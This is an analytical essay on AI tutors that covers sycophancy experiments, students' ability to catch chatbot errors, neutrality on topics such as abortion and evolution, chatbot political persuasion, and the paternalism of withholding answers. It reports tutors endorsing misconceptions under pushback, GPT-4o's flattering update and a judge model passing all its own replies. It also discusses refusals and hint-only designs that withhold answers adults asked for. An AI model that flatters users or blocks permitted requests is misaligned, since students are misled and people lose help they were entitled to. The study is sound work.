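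In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) had a simulated student state a misconception and push back against an AI tutor's reply, then scored the tutor's second reply. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 endorsed the misconception or blurred the correction in 14.1 per cent of 4,529 replies. The two models had almost identical overall rates but gave way to different kinds of pressure.

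| How the student pushed back | GPT-5.2 gave way | Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Defended the mistake with advanced jargon | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Cited notes or a teacher | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Asked not to be told they were wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |

These rates depend heavily on who does the scoring. The same two models also judged the replies, and GPT-5.2 marked none of its own as sycophantic. Kasneci and Kasneci settled the 530 disagreements between the judges themselves and counted 520 of those replies as sycophantic. They also reread 98 replies that both judges had passed and found ten of them sycophantic. If that held for all such replies, the true rate would be above 20 per cent. But they knew what they were looking for, and it can be hard to tell whether a reply is gently correcting a student or giving in.

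Some teachers would defend the softer replies, since a student's notes may follow the teacher's conventions and a blunt correction can make a student give up. Kasneci and Kasneci accept both points and count a reply as a failure only if it leaves the misconception uncorrected. A tutor can kindly correct a worried student's error by saying, "You've cleared the brackets, which is the right first move, but the 3 has to multiply the 4 as well."

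Students also doubt correct work. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 recent models on engineering problems about trusses, the frameworks of straight bars used in bridges and roofs. The models saw a correct solution with a message from a student who was sure it was wrong, because friends, the professor and the answer key all had a different result. On problems they had solved themselves, the models rejected the student's correct solution between 1.6 per cent (Gemini 4 Argon) and 50 per cent (GLM-5.3-Flash) of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5 per cent of the problems but confirmed only 78 per cent of the correct solutions.

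A professor and an answer key are good reasons to look again, so a human tutor might well hesitate too. Apostolakis and colleagues also never showed the models correct work with a neutral question, so some of the rejections may be ordinary mistakes. But when a student's solution contained an error and the student just asked whether it was right, every model found the faulty step at least 90 per cent of the time, so most of them could evidently check the work. The problem also seems fixable, since Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 70.5 per cent of correct solutions and Gemini 4 Argon confirmed 98.5 per cent.

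### Why models learn to agree

The usual explanation for sycophancy is training on people's approval. Developers usually train a chatbot on ratings much as Google trained LearnLM, but raters pick the better of two replies instead of judging how well each one follows an instruction. Suppose a student who believes x = 22/3 compares "Great start!" with "That isn't right yet". The first reply is more pleasant to read, and the student can't see that it is worse. If enough raters prefer replies like the first, training rewards agreement, though nobody intended it to.

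In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that people comparing AI replies were more likely to prefer those that matched the user's views, and sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o conspicuously flattering, and said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

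Training on human approval is probably not the only cause of sycophancy. Sharma's team found some sycophancy before that training began, and Arvin notes that researchers still debate the mechanism. A chatbot trained on human writing may also have learned that people who suggest an answer often have a reason for it. Schools can't rely on students' ratings to detect sycophancy, because a student who gets undeserved praise is likely to rate it well. England's rules for AI products in schools already address flattery and false confidence.

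### Do students notice when the tutor is wrong?

For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues built a statistics chatbot and planted factual errors in its replies. Participants had an online textbook and a search engine, and could report problems using a button on each reply. *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens News, 2025), an account from the lead researcher's university, says that the 177 participants had only about a 15 per cent chance of reporting an error, although they earned a small bonus for doing so.

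Participants whose chatbot made errors got 25 to 30 per cent of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66 per cent for those whose chatbot made none. The study was not fully randomised, but differences between the groups are unlikely to explain a gap that large. Many participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew. That is sensible for an expert, but a beginner knows too little to notice many conflicts. Participants who trusted the chatbot less caught more of its errors.

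Errors may do less harm when they are obvious. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 learners to get maths feedback that was always right, wrong half the time or always wrong, or to get no feedback. Learners whose feedback was always right improved more than those who got none, and, surprisingly, so did learners whose feedback was always wrong. Those who got only wrong feedback were more confused and spent longer on the problems, and Steinbach and colleagues think they noticed the errors and worked things out for themselves. The group whose feedback was wrong half the time showed no clear benefit, perhaps because they couldn't tell which feedback to believe. The test after each lesson used the same questions as the test before it, so the improvements aren't evidence of deeper understanding.

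### Do warnings help?

A general warning is the easiest remedy, and most chatbots already carry one. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, tested one on 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo. Some read that the cartoon fox guiding them could make mistakes and that they should think critically about its advice. The others read only that they should follow its messages carefully. The warned students asked the fox for 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 for the others, but made about as many errors and took about as long. The fox never made a mistake, so the experiment couldn't show whether the warning would help students catch one.

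Weijers, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *From Intuition to Understanding*, told physics students to treat an AI as a fallible peer that could get up to 40 per cent of questions wrong. Students who discussed their own mistakes with it scored 73.2 per cent on a later test, compared with 62.7 per cent for students who discussed the history of physics. Honesty about the AI's limits evidently didn't stop them learning from it. However, no group used the AI without the warning, so the warning may not have contributed to the gain.

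A chatbot can also express doubt in every reply. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), learners with such a chatbot adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. When every reply expresses doubt, students can't use that doubt to decide which replies to check. Shorter replies did help learners spot errors of logic.

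Another approach is to make students answer first. In *Shaping Credibility Judgments in Human–GenAI Partnership via Weaker LLMs*, Islam, Akgun and Billah (2026) ran a semester-long trial with 42 American undergraduates on a data visualisation course. They deliberately used a small, error-prone model that runs on a laptop. One group had to work out an answer before consulting it, another had to check its output against course materials, and a third could use it freely. By the end, the answer-first group rated the AI's credibility at 5.65, the checking group at 6.22 and the free-use group at 6.60. Walker and colleagues note that the checking group didn't differ significantly from the free-use group.

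Students who have their own answer can compare it with the AI's, which the beginners in the statistics study couldn't do. But Islam and colleagues measured only what students said about the AI, not whether they checked more, learned more, or gave a more accurate rating when they rated it lower. A lower rating is probably an improvement if the model is weak, but it might not be if the model is nearly always right.

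### Why the aim is well-placed trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that wanting more trust in general makes no sense, because we should trust only the trustworthy. The same applies to wanting more distrust. In the trial described in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, a student who rejected every message LearnLM drafted would have rejected about 720 correct ones for each factual error avoided.

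Students sometimes trust AI too little. In 315 conversations about quiz questions, *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) found 46 in which students ignored correct advice from ChatGPT and got the question wrong. This was more common than going wrong by following incorrect advice. Researchers tend to overlook this problem. For example, the tutoring risks listed by Hazra and colleagues include too much trust in the AI's authority, but not too little.

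Children may also mean something different by trust. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), 115 learners aged 8 to 18 built their own chatbots. Some of the younger ones built a chatbot to give wrong answers and still called it trustworthy, because it did what they had built it to do. Older students linked trust to a chatbot's openness about its limits. A ten-year-old may not understand a tutor's advice to "trust carefully" without examples.

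A tutor could teach well-placed trust by showing students what to check and how. It could invite a student to substitute x = 10 into the equation, cite the textbook page a claim comes from, or say it is sure of the algebra but less sure it has read a photographed diagram correctly. This works only if the tutor's response to a challenge depends on whether the student is right. A sycophantic tutor gives in to good and bad objections alike, so students learn only that pushing back works. A trial could test for this by counting how often the tutor accepts wrong replies and how often it rejects right ones. Most of the experiments above counted at most one of these mistakes.

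### Should a tutor take sides on evolution or abortion?

Many people disagree about both evolution and abortion, so the two together are a good test of any rule for handling disagreement.

One rule is to stay neutral. From the late 1960s, Lawrence Stenhouse's Humanities Curriculum Project in Britain asked teachers to act as neutral chairs when pupils discussed subjects such as war and race, because Stenhouse did not want a teacher's authority to settle questions on which adults differ. Neutrality works well for abortion. But people also disagree about evolution. In a 2024 Gallup poll, 37 per cent of American adults said that God created humans in their present form within roughly the last 10,000 years. A tutor that stayed neutral wherever people disagree would therefore mislead students about the evidence for evolution. The philosopher Mary Warnock also objected that a teacher who never reaches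 a conclusion can't show pupils how to get from evidence to one.

Michael Hand, a British philosopher of education, argues that teachers may promote a view when the evidence or argument for it is decisive, and should otherwise help students examine the alternatives without steering them. A teacher can persuade students of a view by showing them a decisive case for it, but without one has to rely on something other than reasons to get agreement, which Hand regards as indoctrination. By this criterion, a tutor should teach evolution as true, because fossils, anatomy and DNA all support it. On abortion, it should explain the main arguments and leave the conclusion to the student.

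A tutor can also apply Hand's criterion to each part of a question separately. In a debate on abortion, a student may claim that abortion causes breast cancer. Large studies have found that it doesn't, so the tutor should correct the claim whichever side the student is on. Fossils don't show whether God had a purpose in evolution, so a tutor that used them to argue against religious belief would go beyond the evidence.

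It is hard to agree on which arguments are decisive. In 2007 Hand argued that schools should teach that gay relationships are not morally wrong, because the arguments against them fail. Many religious parents would say that this takes sides on an open question. Some philosophers similarly think that the case for or against abortion is decisive. The criterion depends on whether the argument is good enough, but someone has to judge that, and for a chatbot they have to judge it in advance.

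In *The Political Classroom* (2015), Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy treat a policy question as open while it is still being contested in legislatures, courts and elections, and leave questions of fact to the evidence. This test gives the same results as Hand's criterion on evolution and abortion, but the two can differ on a question such as same-sex marriage, where a weak argument may still have powerful supporters.

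Hess and McAvoy studied about a thousand students in 21 high schools in the American Midwest. Some of the teachers shared their political views with students and others kept them private. Most students thought it was fine for a teacher to share a view, but they disliked teachers who pushed one. Some teachers who meant to stay neutral revealed their views through jokes and sarcasm, which Hess and McAvoy call "political seepage". They conclude that teachers should use their judgement about whether to share their views, and that the right choice depends on the class. Students could be comfortable with a teacher sharing a view and still be influenced by it.

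The case for disclosure is weaker for a chatbot. A teacher who explains a position on abortion shows students how a particular person, whose life and commitments they know something about, reached a view. A chatbot's stated view comes from its training, and a student can't ask what experience led to it. The tutor can instead meet Warnock's objection by showing how other people reasoned. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1971 that even if a fetus has a right to life, that doesn't give it a right to use someone else's body. Don Marquis argued in 1989 that abortion is wrong for the same reason that killing an adult is, because it takes away a valuable future. A student who can explain both arguments and their weakest points has learned more about reasoning than one who knows the chatbot's view.

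### Can a chatbot change political opinions?

Tutors have a practical reason to be cautious about taking sides, since chatbots have shifted people's political views in experiments. In 2024 Yujin Potter and colleagues had 935 American voters talk about the presidential candidates with chatbots that nobody had told to persuade them. Joe Biden's lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Jillian Fisher and colleagues gave about 300 Republicans and Democrats a chatbot that leaned left, leaned right or was neutral. Those given a left- or right-leaning chatbot moved towards its side even when it opposed their own party, though they probably had no firm opinions on many of the topics, which were obscure.

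Chatbots that try to persuade have larger effects. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in 2025 on conversations about 707 political issues between 19 models and nearly 77,000 British adults. The most persuasive chatbots made the most factual claims, and the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. More than a third of the effect remained a month later.

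These experiments tested only adults. Surveys that follow people over time suggest that political attitudes change most easily in early adulthood, so teenagers could be easier to sway, but they may also care less about opinions from a homework tool. A tutor discussing a set text is also quite different from a chatbot arguing for a candidate. Still, Potter's result suggests that a tutor could influence students without anyone intending it to, through which arguments it puts first and which it explains best. A school could check for this by asking students their opinions before and after a unit on abortion, with a random half using the tutor.

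### Are honesty and hearing opponents neutral values?

A tutor that takes no side on abortion can still teach students how to discuss it. It can expect them to be honest about the evidence, give reasons and state an opponent's case fairly. Philosophers call these *procedural values* because they concern how people reach conclusions. Students who support abortion rights and students who oppose them can hold all of these values.

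Critics reply that these values aren't neutral either. Some religious communities think children should learn moral truth from scripture and their elders before they weigh alternatives, which conflicts with treating every view as something to argue about. In the 1980s, Christian parents in Hawkins County, Tennessee, objected to school reading books partly because they exposed children to other beliefs without saying those beliefs were wrong. A federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that this exposure didn't violate their religious freedom. In 2025, however, the US Supreme Court sided with Maryland parents who wanted to withdraw their children from lessons using storybooks with gay and transgender characters.

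The critics are right that procedural values are values, so a school has to defend them rather than call them neutral. Some are much easier to defend than others. No tutor can teach algebra or history without giving reasons and being honest about evidence, and religious schools teach both subjects. Asking a twelve-year-old to make the best case against their family's moral beliefs demands more, and parents have a stronger objection to it. Gutmann would answer that future citizens must learn to deliberate with people they disagree with. That is a good argument for students hearing opposing views at some point in school, but it doesn't require a maths tutor to raise abortion, or any tutor to press a reluctant child.

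A tutor can also apply procedural values unfairly. Suppose a Catholic student writes that abortion is wrong because every human being has a soul from conception. If the tutor replies that this is only a belief and asks for a real reason, but accepts "a woman has a right to control her body" from another student without comment, it has taken a side. Both statements are moral premises that opponents reject. A fair tutor would ask both students what follows from their premise, why someone might doubt it, and what they would say to that person.

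## Is it paternalistic to withhold an answer?

*Paternalism* means overriding what a person wants for that person's own good. A tutor that won't tell a student what x is may be doing this, since the student has asked for the answer and the tutor withholds it because the student will supposedly be better off without it. Nobody disputes the value of x, so this differs from taking no side on abortion, which leaves the conclusion to the student.

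### What counts as paternalism?

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may force an adult to do something only to prevent harm to others, not merely for the adult's own good. Gerald Dworkin's essay *Paternalism* finds two arguments behind this. The first is that adults usually know their own interests better than outsiders do, so interfering tends to do more harm than good. The second is that choosing for oneself is valuable whatever the result. Dworkin points out that the first argument creates only a presumption against interfering, which good evidence could overturn in a particular case.

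Dworkin later gave a definition in *Paternalism*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One person treats another paternalistically, by doing something or by not doing it, when all of these are true:

- It interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
- The other person has not consented.
- The only reason for it is a belief that it will improve the other person's welfare or promote their interests, values or good.

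Some refusals aren't paternalistic because they aren't meant for the student's own good. A tutor that won't write a student's graded essay may be protecting other students, whose honest marks would look worse beside it. A company may block answers because schools won't buy a tutor that gives them. Motives are usually mixed, though, and Dworkin admits that it may be too strict to require that the person's own good be the only motive.

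It is harder to say whether a refusal interferes with anyone's liberty. Dworkin describes a father who doubts that one of his children can manage money, so he leaves that child's share to a sibling to spend on the child's behalf. The child had no legal claim to the money, so it isn't clear that the father has interfered with the child's liberty. A student likewise has no obvious claim to a solution from a tutoring company. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin thinks paternalism is substituting your judgement for someone else's on a matter that is theirs to decide, because you think yours is better, whether or not you interfere with their liberty. She gives the example of refusing to help someone build shelves because they rely on help too much. On her account, a homework tutor that refuses for the same reason can be paternalistic even if the student can get the answer elsewhere.

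An act can be paternalistic and still be right. In Mill's example, a man is about to step onto a damaged bridge, and nobody speaks his language well enough to warn him. A *soft paternalist* would hold him back only to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him go if he still wanted to cross. A *hard paternalist* would sometimes stop him even if he knew. The philosopher Joel Feinberg defended the soft version. A tutor that followed Feinberg would make sure the student understood that copying a solution gives no practice, and would then hand it over.

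A student who thinks that copying solutions will prepare her for Friday's test has chosen a bad way to get what she wants, while a student who doesn't care about algebra wants something else. Dworkin calls correcting only mistakes like the first student's weak paternalism, and overriding what people want strong paternalism. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* similarly distinguishes judging people by a standard within their own outlook, which includes their "ideal" self, from judging them by one wholly outside it. A tutor that encourages persistence because it is admirable, whether or not students agree, is using an outside standard.

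### Three people ask for an answer

Suppose a ten-year-old at school asks what 3/4 − 1/3 is, and the tutor asks for a common denominator first. This is probably paternalistic by Dworkin's definition, since the child wanted the answer and hasn't agreed to wait. But Mill didn't extend his principle to children, and for a child he would put the burden of proof on whoever objects to the interference. Hardly anyone thinks a teacher wrongs a child by withholding the answer key. The serious objection at this age is that withholding may not work, since children of about ten learned more in Sinha and Kapur's pooled studies when the explanation came first.

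Suppose a seventeen-year-old has a physics problem due tomorrow and a history exam the same morning. She knows she will learn no physics from copying the solution, but she asks for it because she has decided that history matters more tonight. She understands what she is choosing, so a soft paternalist would have no reason to refuse, and only a hard paternalist would. She is also nearly an adult. But her physics teacher would refuse too, and few people would call that oppressive. The teacher is responsible for her physics in a way that a chatbot on her phone is not, unless her school or her parents have given it that job.

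ChatGPT now decides such cases partly by age. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version for anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18. When a teenager seems to be looking for a shortcut through an assignment, a reminder redirects them to study mode. Teenagers can also schedule study mode. A student will leave this version when she turns 18, though her reasons for wanting the solution may not have changed. Adults whom the system mistakes for teenagers will get the reminders too.

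The simplest case involves an adult. A nurse has to send a staffing spreadsheet before midnight and asks a chatbot for a formula. If the chatbot replied with a guiding question, it would be treating her as a student though she never asked to be one, and she would be right to be annoyed.

The case is different if the nurse switched on a teaching mode last week because she wanted to learn spreadsheets. She consented to hints, so by Dworkin's definition they aren't paternalistic. Tonight she wants to withdraw that consent. Philosophers often compare such cases to Ulysses, who told his sailors to tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens safely, and to ignore him if he begged for release. The nurse gave no such order, so the tutor should let her leave the mode. If she had asked it to lock the answers until an exam on Friday, it would have a much better reason to keep withholding them.

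### Reasons to withhold

Children have limited authority over their own education. Most have to go to school and learn fractions whether they want to or not, partly because nobody can judge the value of a subject before learning some of it. It would be odd to then give children the final say in whether to practise fractions. But this argument supports the authority of parents and schools, and a software company has that authority only if they have chosen its tutor.

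Feinberg offered a deeper justification in his 1980 essay *The Child's Right to an Open Future*. Adults have rights that a child can't use yet, such as choosing a career or a religion. Feinberg thought others must hold these rights in trust until the child grows up, and can violate them in advance by closing off options. One of his examples was the Amish parents who won the right to take their children out of school after eighth grade in a 1972 US Supreme Court case. A child who leaves school at fourteen will find it very hard to become a doctor. Similarly, a student who hands every equation to a chatbot may reach eighteen unable to study engineering, and may wish someone had stopped them.

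Feinberg's argument is a good reason to make sure that students learn basic skills such as algebra by the end of school. But it doesn't justify insisting that every student struggle with every exercise, because copying one answer doesn't close off any of a student's future options. Claudia Mills, a philosopher and children's author, also objects that nobody can keep every future open, since an hour spent on one pursuit is an hour taken from another. A student who spends an evening on guided algebra questions, for example, might miss violin practice.

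Students also misjudge what they have learned, as those who used GPT Base in Turkey did. *Do AI tutors empower or enslave learners?* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Louis Deslauriers and others in which students in active classes learned more than students in lectures but felt they had learned less. The students apparently took the effort as a sign that they were doing badly. A student who asks for the answer because easy studying feels effective is like the man who doesn't know about the bridge, so even a soft paternalist may step in. But the soft paternalist steps in to inform, so once the tutor has shown a student how their unassisted scores compare with their guesses, this argument gives it no further reason to refuse. The argument also doesn't apply to every student, since those at Middlebury who had used AI estimated its effect on their scores fairly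 accurately.

The last argument is that students consent in advance by enrolling. Someone who pays for a language course has agreed to do exercises and can hardly complain that the teacher won't do them. This argument works well for adults and fairly well for university students, but not for children, because the law requires them to be at school. Even an adult's consent has limits. Enrolling in a statistics course means accepting work that the lecturer thinks useful, but not difficulty that serves no purpose. And a student who enrolled in September hasn't obviously agreed to a chatbot that the university bought in November.

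### What refusing costs

Students can usually get the answer in another browser tab. Defenders of withholding sometimes argue that it therefore hardly restricts students' liberty. But this also weakens the case for withholding, because a student who switches to an ordinary chatbot gets the answer with no teaching. Withholding then affects mainly the students who follow the rules, and they are probably not the ones who most need it.

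Refusing to answer can also insult a competent student, such as the one preparing for the Zhongkao who only wanted to check her work. A tutor that responds to her with "What do you think the first step might be?" assumes that she is either ignorant or lazy. Human teachers do this too, but they usually know the student and can apologise. The insult is much smaller if the tutor lets her show that she can do the problem, or believes her when she says she can.

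Guiding questions take more time from some students than from others. In the fencing experiment by Asher and colleagues, they added about two minutes per problem, which would come to about half an hour over fifteen homework problems of that difficulty. A student with dyslexia who reads and types at half the usual speed would lose about an hour, and so would one who uses a screen reader and has to listen to each message. A student who works in a shop until nine in the evening has less time to spare. Schools often give students with disabilities extra time in exams because giving everyone the same time would be unfair to them. A tutor that makes everyone answer the same number of questions before it explains anything needs a similar adjustment, and teachers should be able to make that change without asking the company.

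These objections apply most strongly to a flat refusal. Most tutors use milder methods, which raise different questions.

### Nudges and boosts

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the *nudge*, a way of presenting choices that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding anything or greatly changing financial incentives. A cafeteria nudges students by putting fruit at eye level, and an employer nudges staff by enrolling them in a pension they can easily leave. Thaler and Sunstein call this "libertarian paternalism" because it leaves every option open and is meant to help people reach goals they already have.

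In 2017 Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff contrasted the nudge with the *boost*, which improves people's ability to choose for themselves. For example, teaching people to turn percentages into counts, such as "of 1,000 people tested, 10 have the disease", makes it easier for them to interpret a medical test. A nudge can work on people who don't notice it, but a boost is hard to give in secret because it needs their cooperation. They also suggest a way to tell the two apart. People tend to go back to what they did before once a nudge is removed, while the effect of a boost should last.

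The table applies these ideas to four common designs.

| Design | Can the student still get the answer from the tutor? | Is it a nudge? |
|---|---|---|
| A hint appears first, with a button for the full solution | Yes, at once | Yes |
| The solution opens only after a wait | Yes, later | Yes if the wait is a few seconds, hardly if it is twenty minutes |
| The tutor refuses | No | No, because it removes an option |
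| The teacher gets a report of who asked for answers | Yes, but the teacher will know | No, because it attaches a cost to asking |

Giving a hint by default is the easiest approach to justify, because a student who is tired, busy or already competent can skip it. It works partly because students tend to accept the default, though, and students in a hurry are less likely to. Making students wait for an answer is fair if they can use the time, but a student who doesn't know where to start gains little from waiting.

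The report is the hardest to classify. If the teacher uses it to decide what to explain the next day, as ASSISTments teachers do, its main purpose is better teaching and it may not be paternalistic. If it is meant to make students ashamed to ask, it is closer to a threat than a nudge. Favero and colleagues warn in their 2025 paper that students who know a system is storing and analysing everything they write may become less willing to make mistakes. That would discourage them from trying before they ask, which the report is meant to encourage. Reporting only which problems the class found hard would mostly avoid this.

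None of the four is a boost by itself, since a student can go through all of them without learning anything about how to study. The messages in Roll and colleagues' Help Tutor may have worked only as a nudge on their own, but once the researchers added lessons on when to ask for help, the improvement lasted after the messages stopped, as Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff would expect of a boost. Boosts raise few worries about paternalism, but they take longer to deliver and students have to want them.

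### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

Companies that build chatbots have to decide how the chatbots respond when someone pastes in a problem. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, includes two examples with opposite outcomes (OpenAI, 2025). In the first, a developer has told the model to tutor a ninth-grader without giving solutions. The student has to find the sides of a garden that has an area of 40 square metres and is 3 metres longer than it is wide, and tells the model to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. The model should keep guiding the student. In the second, no developer has told the model to act as a tutor, and a user asks for the solution to x + y = 7 and x − y = 1. The model should solve it, giving x = 4 and y = 3, without asking whether it is homework.

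The difference comes from who gave the instruction. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a developer's instructions outrank a user's, and without instructions from either, the model should assume that users want to learn and improve in the long run. If a request seems to conflict with that goal, the model may briefly say so but should then respect the user's decision. For homework, this is almost exactly Feinberg's soft paternalism. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the main changes to the Model Spec since then concern safety and relationships for teenage users and how the model handles false premises.

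OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company is reluctant to go further. If it trained models to decide which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions for a vast number of people. It gives developers much more freedom, on the grounds that those who restrict users too much will lose to competitors. That is a reasonable expectation for a recipe app, but in schools the district buys the tutor and students have to use it. A student who finds it unbearable can't switch to another, and the developer may never hear about it.

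Anthropic's approach, published in January 2026, relies more on the model's judgement. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them, but also to care about their deeper interests, which can differ from what they ask for. They therefore consider reliance on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude should then just supply it. The situation is different if the person has said they want to improve their own skills.

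By this test, the nurse should get her formula. A student who has mentioned wanting to understand equations before Friday's exam should get some teaching, even if tonight's message just says "solve this". If this is paternalism at all, it is paternalism by an internal standard, in Ben-Moshe's terms. But Claude has to guess what the student would think on reflection. The seventeen-year-old with a history exam might reflect carefully and still want the physics solution. If Claude assumed that every student would, on reflection, want to struggle, it would be applying its designers' standard instead of the student's.

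OpenAI's rules avoid some of this guessing, but under them a fourteen-year-old who never mentions learning would get the same full solution as the nurse. The reminders in ChatGPT for Teens partly correct for that. The two companies largely agree about tutors that schools set up, since Anthropic also expects Claude to follow a school's instruction not to give solutions. Askell and Carlsmith add that Claude should by default tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere. A student then at least knows that the tutor is withholding something, and can complain to the school about the rule.

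### What if nobody is sure that withholding works?

Philosophers call interference that aims to improve what people know or believe *epistemic paternalism*. Alvin Goldman introduced the term in 1991, using the example of American judges, who often don't let jurors hear about a defendant's earlier crimes because jurors might give them too much weight and reach the wrong verdict. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij went further in a 2013 book, arguing that people are too confident in their own judgement to accept help with it voluntarily, so others may sometimes have to impose it. His argument fits the students who think they are learning well from copied solutions.

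Ahlstrom-Vij attached two conditions. The gain in knowledge must not conflict with the person's other interests, and the available evidence must make it highly likely that everyone affected will end up knowing more than they otherwise would. A tutor that never gives an answer fails the second condition, because it does nothing for students who already understand or who know too little to answer its questions. Hints also did worse than immediate answers in the trial by Cao and colleagues. Its participants were 32 years old on average, so the result is a particular warning against withholding answers from adults. Cao and colleagues also cite a review of 40 studies in which students learned far more from feedback that included an explanation than from feedback that only marked an answer or gave the correct one. Another study they cite found that explanations most helped weaker students, the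 group that refusing to answer is usually supposed to protect.

A tutor that asks for one attempt and then explains does much better by this standard. The evidence that copying answers teaches little is fairly strong, an attempt takes a minute or two, and the student gets the explanation anyway. It still won't help some students, such as those checking work they have already done on paper. But taken literally, Ahlstrom-Vij's condition would also rule out ordinary homework, since some students in any class don't need it. A school could reasonably settle for a rule that benefits most students and lets the rest opt out easily, and opting out should be easier when the benefit is less certain.

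Weak evidence doesn't in itself favour giving the answer. Thaler and Sunstein point out that any way of presenting choices makes some of them more likely, and a chatbot that solves whatever a child pastes in also influences how the child studies. If the evidence for the two designs were equally poor, a school would still have to choose one for its ten-year-olds, and it could defend either. An adult who asks for the answer should get it unless there is a strong reason against it. Even strong evidence that withholding answers improves learning might not justify doing so for adults, because it bears only on Mill's argument about consequences. The nurse may know that she would learn more from working out the formula herself, and still prefer to send the spreadsheet and go to bed.

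## Who should choose the values when a few systems teach millions?

A teacher who presses children to argue about abortion affects one classroom, while a chatbot company can affect students in many countries on the same day. OpenAI said in February 2026 that more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week. Tutors made for schools reach fewer people, but ALEKS alone has more than four million students a year, and Khan Academy counted about 700,000 school users of Khanmigo in 2024–25.

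Some governments now choose one system for a whole country. Estonia began AI Leap in September 2025, a programme meant to give about 20,000 upper-secondary students AI tools, including an education version of ChatGPT, and to add more schools a year later. El Salvador announced in December 2025 that it would bring Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to more than a million students in over 5,000 state schools within two years. These figures were plans, and actual use may be lower, because students given the AI tutor Khanmigo have often ignored it.

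There are also fewer underlying systems than brands, because many tutoring products run on models from the same few companies. Davies, in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, warns that firms building on models tuned to agree with users and answer quickly may have to work against that tuning. A district that changes its tutor may therefore get a product with the same tendencies.

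### What scale changes

Suppose an AI tutor marks the correct line x − 4 = 6 as an error. A teacher who did this would mislead thirty students, and one of them might find out from a friend in another class. If both classes use the same AI tutor, the friend has also seen the line marked as an error.

Companies make larger mistakes too. In April 2025, a single OpenAI update to GPT-4o made one of the world's most popular chatbots flatter its users. In July 2025, five months before El Salvador's announcement, Grok praised Hitler in public posts after xAI changed its instructions. But central control also makes mistakes faster to fix. OpenAI withdrew its update within days and xAI fixed Grok within a day, while a ministry may need years to get thousands of teachers to drop a bad habit.

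This works only if somebody notices the mistake. Anyone can see that a chatbot is praising Hitler, but it could take years to notice that a tutor is making students slightly less likely to check their work. If every school uses the same tutor, researchers also have no comparison group.

With a single AI tutor, students also lose the variety that comes from changing teachers. A child who learns little from one maths teacher usually gets another the next year, who may be good at different things, as Jackson found of teachers in North Carolina. A district's AI tutor may be the same from age eight to eighteen.

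### Do people who use the same chatbot end up with the same ideas?

In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser reported an experiment in which about 300 people wrote eight-sentence stories. Some could ask GPT-4 for one idea, and others for up to five. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as better, especially those by less creative writers. But these stories resembled each other more, by about a tenth on a software measure of similarity, so readers as a group got less variety.

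Vishakh Padmakumar and He He found a possible cause. They asked people to write argumentative essays with no help, with GPT-3, or with a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on human feedback. Only the feedback-trained version made the essays more alike. The similarity came from the text the model supplied, and the sentences people wrote themselves were no less varied.

AI can also make people's writing converge on one culture's style. Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha had 118 people in India and the United States write about subjects such as food and festivals, with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions made the Indian participants write more like Americans, and their essays lost some cultural detail. In a small Chinese experiment with 61 students, Qinghan Liu and colleagues found that students' ideas were still more alike a month after they stopped using ChatGPT, though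 the boost to their creativity had disappeared.

Other results point the opposite way. Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues showed AI-generated ideas to more than 800 people who were thinking of new uses for everyday objects, and frequent exposure made the group's ideas more varied. In the Bocconi experiment, ChatGPT didn't make students' ideas more similar.

So convergence is a risk when a chatbot supplies the content, but it isn't inevitable. These experiments all studied writing and brainstorming, not tutoring. A tutor that asks for the student's own idea first should narrow students' ideas less than one that offers its own, though it might still teach them all to structure arguments the same way.

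### Can one curriculum change what a generation believes?

In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill called a general state education "a mere contrivance for moulding people to be exactly like one another". He wanted the state to ensure that every child was educated, but to run schools only as one experiment among many competing ones. He thought state examinations on disputed subjects should test students on what people believe and on what grounds, without requiring them to agree.

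The best evidence that he was right to worry comes from China. Between 2004 and 2010 the government introduced new high-school politics textbooks, with the stated aim of shaping students' political views. In *Curriculum and ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University who had started high school between 2006 and 2009, and compared those who had studied the old books with those who had studied the new ones.

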